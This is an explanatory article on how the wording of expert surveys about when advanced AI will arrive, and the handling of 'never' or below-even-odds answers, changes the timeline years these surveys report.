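# Conditional and below-even-odds answers in expert surveys on when advanced AI will arrive

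## What do surveys on AI timelines ask, and what is a below-even-odds answer?

Surveys on AI timelines ask experts when machines will match or exceed people at most or all of the work that people do. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 surveys when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The largest recent surveys go to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Organisers now mostly ask for probabilities, but the public usually hears a single year, the one by which the group as a whole puts the chance at 50%.

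If a survey asks in which year the probability of advanced AI reaches 50%, an expert who gives it only a 30% chance of ever existing has no true answer. The organisers have to decide whether to offer experts a way to say that, and how to treat such replies when they calculate the group's year. Both decisions can change the year they publish.

### The curve behind the answers

For any future year, an expert can state a probability that the event will have happened by then. These probabilities form the expert's *cumulative curve* (in statistics, a cumulative distribution function), whose height in year t is F(t). The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. The *50% year* is the first year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The *eventual probability* is the chance that the event ever happens, which is the level at which the curve flattens out in the distant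 future. An expert's curve can flatten out below 100%, although textbook curves normally reach it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their respondents may have thought the machines in question would never come.

Two hypothetical experts answer a survey in 2026. Both give advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 20% by 2046 and 30% by 2066, with the probability rising linearly between those dates. Their forecasts differ after 2066. The patient expert thinks the problem is hard but solvable, so her curve keeps rising, to 50% in 2100 and 100% in 2200. The doubter thinks that if forty years of work on current approaches doesn't succeed, nothing will, so his curve stays at 30% permanently.

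The patient expert has a 50% year of 2100 and an eventual probability of 100%. The doubter has an eventual probability of 30% and no 50% year. His probability is still 30% in the year 5000, so it would be a mistake to record even a year that late as his 50% year. He and the patient expert agree completely about the next four decades, so it would also be a mistake to think of him as someone who expects AI to take a long time.

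A *below-even-odds answer* gives the event less than a 50% chance, either of ever happening or of happening by the last date the survey asks about. An expert who doubts that advanced AI will ever arrive will give such an answer however the question is framed, as long as the survey allows it. An expert who is certain that it will arrive, but probably after 2066, will also give one if the questions stop at that year.

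### Two ways to ask for points on the curve

Surveys usually ask for three points on the curve rather than the whole curve, in one of two ways. In a *fixed-probabilities question*, respondents are given probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate the year in which the curve reaches each one. In a *fixed-years question*, they are given the years and estimate the probability that advanced AI will have arrived by each.

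Müller and Bostrom used fixed probabilities. For each of the three levels, their respondents in 2012 and 2013 either chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) uses both fixed probabilities and fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions each time, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one form of question for the whole questionnaire, to limit confusion. Half the respondents read "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of the milestone, and the other half read "How likely is it" that the milestone exists in 10, 20 and 40 years.

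People give later dates when the question fixes the years and asks for probabilities than when it fixes the probabilities and asks for years, even though both forms ask about the same curve and should in principle get the same answers. Fixing the years can also hide the difference between the patient expert and the doubter. Asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, both write 10%, 20% and 30%, so the data can't distinguish them. Asked for years, the patient expert writes 2036, 2100 and 2180, while the doubter writes 2036 and has no year to give for the other two answers.

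A fixed-years question also has a *last date asked*, beyond which it yields no information. For ESPAI's main question, that date is 40 years ahead. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes this to a typing error, as the organisers had meant to ask about 50 years, as they did in their other questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the same 10, 20 and 40 years, and Zhang and colleagues repeated them in 2019 for the people they recontacted from the 2016 survey, so that the two sets of answers would be comparable. A 2016 respondent whose curve crosses 50% in 2060 is therefore below even odds at the last date asked, but would have been above even odds if the survey had asked about 50 years as intended.

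Many of these questions also include an assumption. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and ESPAI's main question reuses this wording. An expert who fears that war or another catastrophe will halt research has to set that fear aside. This tends to make the date earlier, and the probability that advanced AI ever arrives higher, than what the expert believes all things considered. A year given under such an assumption is a *conditional date*.

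### What has to arrive

A year means nothing until one knows what is supposed to have happened by then, and the main surveys do not agree on that.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as one that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They coined the term to avoid phrases that respondents might associate with a particular camp. They later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, since most professions are not the same as the professions of most working people.

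AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but set a higher standard for it, partly out of concern that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. In ESPAI, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". So a machine that did nearly every job about as well as an ordinary employee, at the same cost, would count as HLMI for Müller and Bostrom but fall well short for AI Impacts.

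Other ESPAI respondents answer a question about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Before answering, these respondents estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. They also observe that HLMI should entail FAOL, or come close to it, because occupations are made of tasks. Yet in the 2023 round the group's forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

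Both the HLMI and FAOL questions include the instruction to think of feasibility, so that gap can't be explained by saying that FAOL requires machines to be at work in the economy and HLMI only in the laboratory. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore misdescribe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND overview that language models largely drafted under human direction and review. They are more convincing when they say that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people forecasting different targets.

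Zhang and colleagues asked their newly recruited respondents about a separate milestone, which they called human-level machine intelligence. It is reached when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition is more precise than "most professions" and less demanding than "every task".

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's 2026 announcement, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human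 labour. A commercially available system that mastered all non-physical work at four times the human cost, but could do no physical work, would meet this definition. It would fail ESPAI's test for HLMI on both price and physical work. LEAP's definition is stricter than ESPAI's in requiring commercial availability, which rules out a laboratory prototype. A footnote to the announcement, however, refers to beating "the top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

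LEAP panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Experts could easily take some years to agree, so strictly speaking, LEAP does not ask when AGI will exist either.

These differences affect who falls below even odds. A researcher might be 80% sure that machines will one day do most professions as well as a typical person, but 40% sure that they will ever do every task better and more cheaply. With the same beliefs, she would be able to name a year by which she sees a 50% chance in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but not in ESPAI.

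### How a low belief gets into the data

Respondents who doubt that advanced AI will arrive can express this in these surveys by ticking a "never" box, by giving a low probability for the last date asked about, or by giving a low chance that it ever arrives and then estimating the year, assuming it does.

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire had a separate "never" box for each of three probabilities, which makes "never" answers easy to misread. The doubter would choose 2036 for 10% and tick "never" for 50% and 90%. His tick at 50% means only that his eventual probability is below one half, and his answer at 10% shows that he thinks the machines are possible. Someone who ticks the box only at 90% may be quite confident, since an eventual probability of 80% would lead to that answer. Any statement that some share of experts "said never" is therefore incomplete without the probability at which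 they said it. Older polls were cruder. Participants at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College chose one period from a list that ended with "more than 50 years" and "never". The doubter thinks the machines will most likely never come, so he would presumably have ticked "never", and the poll would not have recorded the 30% chance he gives them.

In a fixed-years question, an expert expresses a low belief as a probability, such as 30% at 40 years. The expert can give any probability down to zero without having to declare that something will never happen. However, the answer doesn't specify the rest of the curve. It shows only that the 50% year, if there is one, comes after the last date asked. Statisticians call this kind of answer *censored*. In the example, the patient expert and the doubter give the same censored answer, even though they put the eventual probability at 100% and 30% respectively.

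LEAP asks panelists for the probability that the event happens before 2100, and then for the year in which they expect it if it does. The doubter answers 30% to the first question. For the second, he has to assume that the event happens before 2100 and find the year by which half of his 30% has accumulated. His curve passes 15% in 2041. The patient expert answers 50%, and her curve passes 25% in 2056. The doubter therefore names a year fifteen years earlier than hers, even though he thinks the event is less likely. Each year has to be read with the probability given before it, because it marks half of that probability rather than a 50% chance that the event has happened. The first answer covers only arrival before 2100, so it can be lower than the probability that the event ever happens. The patient expert is sure that it eventually will, but she still answers 50%.

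The other half of ESPAI's respondents get the fixed-probabilities form. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows no "never" option on this form, only three probabilities, each of which calls for a number of years. Respondents who think the event will probably never happen can leave the 50% field blank, like anyone else who skips it, or enter a huge number and be counted as expecting it in the very distant future. Few people seem to leave blanks. In 2023, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question, which 10% passed over, asked for the number of years until machines could take over the job of AI researcher. That is roughly what one would expect if a few doubters had no number that fit their view, though people also skip questions for other reasons.

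### The main surveys side by side

| Survey and milestone | Year | Respondents | Question form | Condition attached | Room for a low answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | 2012–13 | 170 | Fixed probabilities | No major disruption of science | "Never" box at each probability |
| ESPAI, HLMI | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 352; 738; 2,778; 1,580 | Half fixed probabilities, half fixed years (10, 20, 40 years ahead) | No major disruption of science | Low probability at 40 years; no "never" box in the fixed-probabilities form |
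| ESPAI, FAOL | Same rounds | Drawn from the same people | Half fixed probabilities, half fixed years (10, 20, 50 years ahead) | None | Low probability at 50 years; no "never" box in the fixed-probabilities form |
| Zhang and colleagues, human-level or high-level machine intelligence | 2019 | 289 new, 49 recontacted | Fixed probabilities or fixed years (up to 50 years ahead for new respondents, 40 for recontacted ones) | No major disruption of science, for recontacted respondents | Low probability at the last date asked, in the fixed-years form |
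| LEAP Wave 8, AGI | April–May 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters, plus members of the public | Chance before 2100, then the year | For the year only: that the event happens before 2100 | Low probability in the first step |

The respondent figures are only partly comparable. ESPAI's are totals for the whole questionnaire, and the one for 2024 comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents were randomly assigned questions, so far fewer people gave any one forecast. In 2023, 1,714 answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, and each of those groups was split again between the two question forms. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, including participants in two sets of conferences that they had helped to organise or host, and counted anyone who belonged to several groups once in each. Their 170 replies may therefore come from slightly fewer than 170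 people. LEAP's superforecasters have strong forecasting records but do not necessarily know much about AI, and LEAP's organisers report their answers separately from those of the experts.

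## Does the form of the question change how many experts fall below even odds?

The form of the question changes the number enough to decide whether experts below even odds look like a minority or a majority. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so people who were asked for years and people who were asked for probabilities should have held much the same beliefs. AI Impacts reported that those naming years put even odds of HLMI a median of 40 years away, while those giving probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at a median of 30%. So at most half of those naming years were below even odds for HLMI within 40 years, compared with at least half of those giving probabilities.

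### Why the two forms should agree

If an expert thinks the probability that advanced AI will have arrived reaches 50% in 2060, she should answer "2060" when a survey asks when the odds become even, and "50%" when it asks for the probability by 2060. More generally, a consistent expert gives a probability below 50% for arrival by year T exactly when her 50% year is later than T. So if a survey randomly assigns each question to half of a large group of consistent experts, the share giving less than 50% for T in one half should match the share naming a year after T in the other, apart from sampling error.

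The medians should also match whether experts give the year by which they see a 50% chance or the probability for a fixed year. Suppose five experts have 50% years that are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 years away, so the median is 40 years. If they instead give probabilities for 40 years ahead, two answers will be above 50%, one will be exactly 50% and two will be below, so the median is 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on ESPAI's 2016 round, calls the two forms logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on the curve of probability over time.

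This reasoning assumes that every expert has a 50% year, but the doubter from the earlier example has none. Only the fixed-years form lets him answer without first rejecting the premise that the probability will reach 50%. Still, he could replace the fifth expert without changing the result. If he writes "never" or a very large number, he still ranks last and the median is still 40 years. He affects the median only if he leaves the field blank, or gives in and names a date much too early.

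### What the randomised comparisons found

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a re-analysis published by AI Impacts, gives the raw answers from ESPAI's 2023 round, before any curve fitting. The table shows them alongside AI Impacts' raw medians for 2016.

| Round and milestone | Years until a 50% chance (fixed-probabilities form) | Probability at 20 years (fixed-years form) | Probability at the last date asked (fixed-years form) |
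|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, HLMI | 40 | 10% | 30% at 40 years |
| 2016, FAOL | 90 | 0.01% | 3% at 50 years |
| 2023, HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% at 40 years |
| 2023, FAOL | 70 | 2% | 10% at 50 years |

In 2023, people who named years put even odds of HLMI 20 years away. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling, from 17 years to 34, when they averaged the fitted curves separately for the 875 people who named years and the 837 who gave probabilities. The 34 years was still slightly shorter than the 37 that both forms together produced in 2022, so the form of the question can't account for the drop between those rounds.

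Medians only set limits on how many people are below even odds. A 2023 question about the job of retail salesperson allows a closer count. According to Adamczewski, when people named the year for 50% odds, 2043 was the 85th percentile of their answers, so about 15% put even odds in 2043 or later. Among people who gave probabilities, the median for 2043 was 50%, so about half gave that year 50% or less. For a consistent person, these two answers are equivalent. Asking for probabilities instead of years therefore roughly tripled the share of experts at or below even odds.

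Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019, among 289 researchers. They report that timelines were 57% shorter under fixed probabilities, but this looks like a slip. Their regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years until a 50% chance, and the coefficient for question form is −0.570. Since e to the power −0.570 is about 0.57, timelines were 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. The same conversion gives 29% shorter for 2016, when Grace and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −0.341. Unlike the raw medians, both percentages depend on fitted curves for anyone still below 50% at the last date asked.

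Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing their regressions to note that none of the significant results would survive Holm's correction, a stricter test for analyses that try many variables at once. This warning matters less for the question form than for their other variables, because they assigned the form at random and the 2016 survey had already shown the direction of the effect. The effect appeared again in ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 surveys.

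The form of the question may also affect whether experts appear to change their minds. Zhang and colleagues compared 49 people's answers with the ones they gave to the same form of the question in 2016. Those who gave probabilities had shifted by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.03), while those who named years showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). With so few people, this is only suggestive.

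### Why do people who name years give earlier dates?

Random assignment shows that the question's form causes the difference, but not how. Doubters may dislike writing "never" and instead give a date they don't believe. Hardly anyone wrote "never" in 2023. AI Impacts recorded a typed "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years, so one such answer among the 875 people who named years for HLMI would have raised the mean above 114,000 years. Adamczewski gives a mean of about 1,310 years for the 50% question, so nobody in the analysed data can have written "never" there. His mean for the 90% question, 457,000 years, is what four such answers would produce.

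Either almost nobody thought that HLMI would probably never arrive, or the form of the question discouraged those who did from saying so. AI Impacts could find out which by giving a random half of these respondents a "never" box.

But reluctance can't be the main cause, because the effect also appears where people have little to be reluctant about. In 2016, people who named years gave AI a 90% chance of being able to win the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years. People who gave probabilities put the chance at 70% after ten years and 99% after fifty. They clearly thought it would happen, but they still expected it much later. Blank answers don't explain much either. On average, 4% of people skipped each question in 2023. Even if all of them had been doubters, the published median would have been the 48th percentile of the whole group instead of the 50th.

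Anchoring, the tendency to drift towards numbers one has just seen, may also explain the difference. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when participants had seen example odds of improbable events. In ESPAI, people who see "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" might take that as the range in which the event belongs. Their forecasts would then be too late for poker, as they were, but too early for remote events. The 2016 answers show the opposite for remote events. People who named years put a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher 50 years away, while people who gave probabilities put the chance at 10% for the same date.

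Anchoring on the percentages fits better. Reading "10%, 50%, 90%" in a row suggests that the event is on its way to near-certainty, and a respondent may then spread three dates over a stretch of future that she can picture. If so, the two forms should disagree most about the 90% point, and in 2016 they did. AI Impacts' table of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, makes a rough check possible:

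- For 15 tasks, people who named years put the 50% point exactly ten years away. People who gave probabilities should then have given ten years a median of 50%. Their median was lower for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five and higher for three.
- For 16 tasks, people who named years put the 90% point exactly 10, 20 or 50 years away. The median probability for that date was below 90% for 14 tasks and above it for two.

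Only 24 to 52 people answered about each task, split between the two forms, and the same people answered about several tasks, so no single comparison means much. Still, the 14 to 2 result is lopsided. People who name years may put the higher probabilities too soon after the lower ones, or people who give probabilities may avoid high numbers. AI Impacts uses the same percentages every time, so its surveys can't be used to tell which explanation is right. A survey could test this by varying the numbers in the question, for example by giving some respondents 5%, 25% and 50%.

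### From "every task" to "every occupation"

Whether a question asks about HLMI or FAOL affects how many people fall below even odds more than the form of the question does. In 2023, the median chance at 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. At 50 years, ten years beyond the last date asked about for HLMI, the median for FAOL was only 10%. People who named years put even odds 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. The gap appears in both forms, so it is separate from the effect of form.

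The group forecasts, which combine both forms, show it in every round that Grace and colleagues compare:

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | Gap at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 10 years |

Since HLMI should entail FAOL, a consistent person should think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. In the group curves, however, the probability of FAOL is well below that of HLMI.

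Sarma and colleagues repeat the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation but attach Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to it. That definition sets a lower standard, so a long gap would make sense. The gap is puzzling because ESPAI's respondents read "every task" in their definition.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Readers of the wider literature therefore mostly see the version of the question that leaves fewer experts below even odds, and may not know that the two versions get puzzlingly different answers.

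### What could explain the gap between tasks and occupations?

AI Impacts also assigns these questions at random, so the gap doesn't arise because more sceptical people answered about occupations. But it assigns them as whole blocks that differ in several ways at once. The wording differs, the FAOL block opens with questions about particular jobs, and only the HLMI block includes the no-disruption assumption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

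The missing assumption alone can't explain the difference in answers. Suppose a respondent would give advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years assuming science isn't disrupted, but only 2% without that assumption. Her overall probability must be at least 30% multiplied by the chance that science isn't disrupted, so she must put that chance below 7%. Few researchers can be that pessimistic about the next two decades.

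Thinking through particular jobs has more going for it. In 2016, the median answers from people who named years ran as follows:

| Question in the FAOL block | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 |
| Surgeon | 30 |
| AI researcher | 50 |
| A job among the last to be automated | 100 |
| All occupations | 90 |

The answer for all occupations is close to the answer for the hardest job that respondents had just thought of. The answers were also close among people who gave probabilities, whose medians at 50 years were 3.5% for that job and 3% for all occupations. Respondents seem to have thought of a difficult job and based their answer for all occupations on it, as the definition requires. Someone answering about HLMI isn't prompted to think of a hard case and may picture typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. In 2023, the jobs that respondents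 most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, close to their own work, where they presumably know best what a machine would have to do.

The people who answered about HLMI put even odds of machines doing *every* task at 40 years, which is sooner than the 50 years in which the FAOL group expected machines to take over the single job of AI researcher. So part of the gap existed before anyone in the FAOL block read the words "full automation of labor". That counts against the idea that the phrase alone explains the gap, for instance by making people think of robots at work throughout the economy.

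Respondents may have understood "task" and "occupation" differently. A task sounds like a well-defined piece of work with a clear end, while an occupation also includes vague responsibilities, dealing with other people, and often physical work. If respondents read the words that way, the two groups were forecasting different things and neither was inconsistent, although those asked about HLMI did not take "every task" literally.

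Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the same survey's 24 years for HLMI than to its 93 for FAOL. This is some evidence that the FAOL figure is the outlier. But the question was about "the tasks studied in this area", so whatever makes people optimistic about tasks may have affected these answers too, and the researchers' areas of study may not add up to all human work.

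To separate the explanations, a survey would have to vary the parts of the FAOL block independently. Some respondents would get the occupations question with no jobs before it, and others would get the HLMI question after the jobs, with the no-disruption assumption included or omitted at random. As long as AI Impacts barely changes its questions, new rounds can confirm the gap but not explain it. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 figures to show how much wording matters.

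### Is either form known to be more accurate?

The evidence that the survey organisers offer does not show that the form of the question changes how many experts fall below even odds. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that recent AI surveys had used fixed probabilities, whereas psychologists who study forecasting use fixed years. They cite two psychology studies, one by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and one by Wallsten and three co-authors, as documenting differences between the forms. They add that there is "no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions", so they average the two. Averaging is reasonable when it is unclear which form is more accurate, but if one form is biased, the average keeps half of the bias. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues still listed the accuracy of the two forms as a question for future research.

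The narrow tasks could in principle show which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, because some of them have come true. An AI system beat top poker players in July 2019, about three years after the 2016 survey. That matches the median year by which people who named years gave a 50% chance of success, and it makes the other group's 70% chance within ten years look too low. The people who named years did worse on the video game Angry Birds, giving a 90% chance that AI would outplay the best humans within six years. No system had done so when Zhang and colleagues published in June 2022, almost exactly six years later, though they say that no large laboratory may have tried.

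Two tasks are too few to show which form is more accurate. If AI progresses faster than experts expected, whichever form produces earlier dates will score better, even if it produces them for a bad reason. A longer list would therefore need to include tasks that AI achieved later than experts expected as well as ones it achieved earlier. Accuracy on tasks a few years away also wouldn't show which form to trust for HLMI, because those dates are decades off and some respondents may doubt that HLMI will ever happen.

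Adamczewski observes that, with effects this large, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He thinks the results still have to be combined to be useful. But combining them doesn't give a true number of experts below even odds, because many respondents would probably have answered on the other side of 50% if they had been randomly assigned the other form.

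## What happens to experts who answer "never"?

Müller and Bostrom left everyone who ticked "never" out of their published medians and means. This barely matters for the year by which respondents gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving, since only 7 of the 170 ticked "never". But 28 ticked it for the 90% year, and counting them would probably push that median from 2075 to about 2100. Other organisers have ranked "never" after every date or reported the share of "never" answers separately, so two surveys of people with identical beliefs could produce different years.

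### How many experts choose "never"?

The highest share of "never" answers comes from AI@50, the 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, whose organisers gave Müller and Bostrom the unpublished results. Participants voted on when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 50 (41%) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 23 chose something sooner. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a list of such polls, gives the median as more than 50 years. Leaving out the "never" voters would not change that median, but it would raise the share who expected such machines within 50 years from 19% to 32%.

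It isn't clear what the fifty were rejecting. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two doubts from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, that many voters were probably students and that they may have thought the question was partly about machine consciousness. Another vote at the conference supports the second doubt. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters chose "never". If those 110 had all voted on the first question too, at least 22 of the fifty believed that people would one day know enough to simulate human thought. They presumably saw something in "every other aspect of human intelligence" that such a simulation would lack.

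In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when "we will achieve Superintelligence". His definition, taken from Bostrom's book on the subject, was an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

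Superintelligence is a much higher standard than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, so one would expect more people to rule it out. Etzioni also asked for a date without naming a probability, so fellows presumably chose "never" if they thought superintelligence merely unlikely and a period if they thought it merely likely. Dafoe and Russell pointed out in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that three-quarters of experts were sure superintelligence would come. That headline would have overstated the result in the other direction, because fellows could pick a period without being certain that superintelligence would come.

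In early 2017, Toby Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question to 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers. For each of the three probabilities, they could choose one of six years from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" or "never". *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) places "never" at the far end of its cumulative charts, so Walsh seems to have kept those answers and ranked them last, but he doesn't say how many there were. The AI researchers' median for a 50% chance was 2061, which falls between two of the listed years, 2050 and 2075. Their median for a 90% chance was 2109, which is later than any listed year, so Walsh must have assigned some date to "after 2100" to calculate it. The answers themselves show only that fewer than half of the AI researchers chose 2100 or earlier for a 90% chance.

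ESPAI still has no "never" box, so nobody knows how many respondents to its fourth round would have ticked one. That round, which AI Impacts ran in 2024 and published in September 2026, puts a 50% chance on HLMI by 2042 and on FAOL by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

A smaller poll from October 2026 did allow that answer. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 3.9%, or four people, said AGI can't be achieved, while 22.3% said it already exists. The 3.9% is far below the 41% of twenty years earlier. Experts may well have changed their minds, but Cybernews also set a much lower standard than "every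 other aspect of human intelligence" and asked different kinds of people.

### Müller and Bostrom's medians with everyone counted

Müller and Bostrom printed the number of "never" answers directly below their results, which makes it possible to put them back.

| Chance of HLMI | Published median | Published mean | "Never" answers | Median with "never" ranked last (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
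| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 | 2042 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 | 2102 |

The median of 170 answers lies between the 85th and the 86th. Assuming everyone who didn't tick "never" named a year, 163 people gave dates for the 50% year. The 85th and 86th of those dates are at about the 52nd and 53rd percentiles, so including the "never" answers moves the median only slightly. For the 90% year there are only 142 dates, and the 85th and 86th are at about the 60th percentile.

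Müller and Bostrom don't say whether anyone left a field blank, but a few blanks would make little difference. If ten people had skipped the 90% question, the new median would be at the 61st percentile of the dates.

The paper doesn't list the years at those percentiles, and its chart of the answers covers three centuries, so readers can only roughly estimate them. The authors planned to put the raw data online, but the results page on the website of PT-AI, the conference series Müller runs, now has only a reference to the paper.

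The last column of the table therefore comes from a calculation that assumes a shape for the dates. A lognormal distribution is a lopsided curve with a long tail, in this case towards late years. Its spread, σ, depends only on the ratio of the mean to the median:

σ² = 2 × ln(mean ÷ median)

Counting from 2013, the published 90% dates have a median of 62 years and a mean of 170, which gives a lognormal curve with σ of about 1.42. The 60th percentile of that curve is about 89 years away, in 2102. The shape seems reasonable, because it implies a standard deviation of 434 years, close to the reported 396. The match is closer for the 50% dates, with an implied 157 years and a reported 153. People like round numbers, so the true medians might well be 2040 and 2100.

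Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts think AI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach overall human ability by 2075. But 2075 is the median only among respondents who thought the probability would ever reach 90%. About 71 of all 170 respondents (42%) gave that year or an earlier one, fewer than the 86 needed for a majority. The count could be slightly higher if several people chose 2075 exactly.

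The mix of respondents affects the 50% year more than the "never" answers do. The largest group, with 72 people, came from two conferences on AGI, a field whose members want to build general intelligence. Their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. Walsh suspected that AGI researchers were predisposed to expect HLMI early, which is one reason he repeated the question with other people.

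### What does "never" at 90% mean?

Since a tick at 90% means only an eventual probability below 90%, it would be wrong to report that 28 of the 170 experts thought HLMI would never exist. Assuming that people answered consistently, anyone who ticked "never" at a lower probability also ticked it at the higher ones, so the three counts divide the respondents as follows:

| Eventual probability of HLMI | Respondents | Share |
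|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% to just under 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 50% to just under 90% | 21 | 12% |
| 90% or more | 142 | 84% |

Twenty-one of the 28 also named a year by which they saw at least a 50% chance of HLMI, so they thought it would probably arrive but weren't sure. The other seven were below even odds, and only two of them came close to calling it impossible. All these probabilities depend on the survey's assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science.

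A survey can also ask for the eventual probability directly. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the American public how likely it is that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist, and allowed any answer from 0% to 100%. The doubter from the earlier example, who gives advanced AI a 30% chance of ever arriving, would answer 70% to the same question about advanced AI, which is more precise than ticking a "never" box.

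### Four ways to treat a "never"

Suppose five experts give their 50% years as 2035, 2045, 2060, 2090 and "never".

| Treatment of "never" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 2052.5 | 2057.5 |
| Enter it as the latest selectable year, 5000 | 2060 | 2646 |
| Rank it later than every date | 2060 | None |
| Report it separately | 2052.5 among the four who gave a year; one in five said "never" | 2057.5 among the same four |

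If the organisers drop the fifth expert, they get the median date among people who think the chance will reach 50% at some point. That date is useful to know, but it doesn't represent the whole panel, and it can move earlier when the panel becomes more sceptical. If the experts who said 2060 and 2090 switch to "never", only 2035 and 2045 remain, and the median falls to 2040, more than twelve years earlier than before.

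Entering "never" as 5000 gives the right median but a meaningless mean. If the menu of years had ended at 2200, the mean would have been 2086 instead of 2646, even with everyone's beliefs unchanged. Entering "never" as 5000 in Müller and Bostrom's data would move the mean 50% year from 2081 to 2201, and the mean 90% year from 2183 to 2647.

Organisers can rank "never" after every date without inventing a year for it. The median is then the first year by which at least half the panel sees a chance of 50% or more. Here it is 2060, when three of the five do, and the fifth expert's "never" doesn't change that. If three of the five had said "never", there would be no median year, and the organisers would have to report that most of the panel never expects even odds. They can't calculate a mean this way, because "never" has no numerical value. This may be why Müller and Bostrom, who published means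 alongside medians, left "never" answers out of both.

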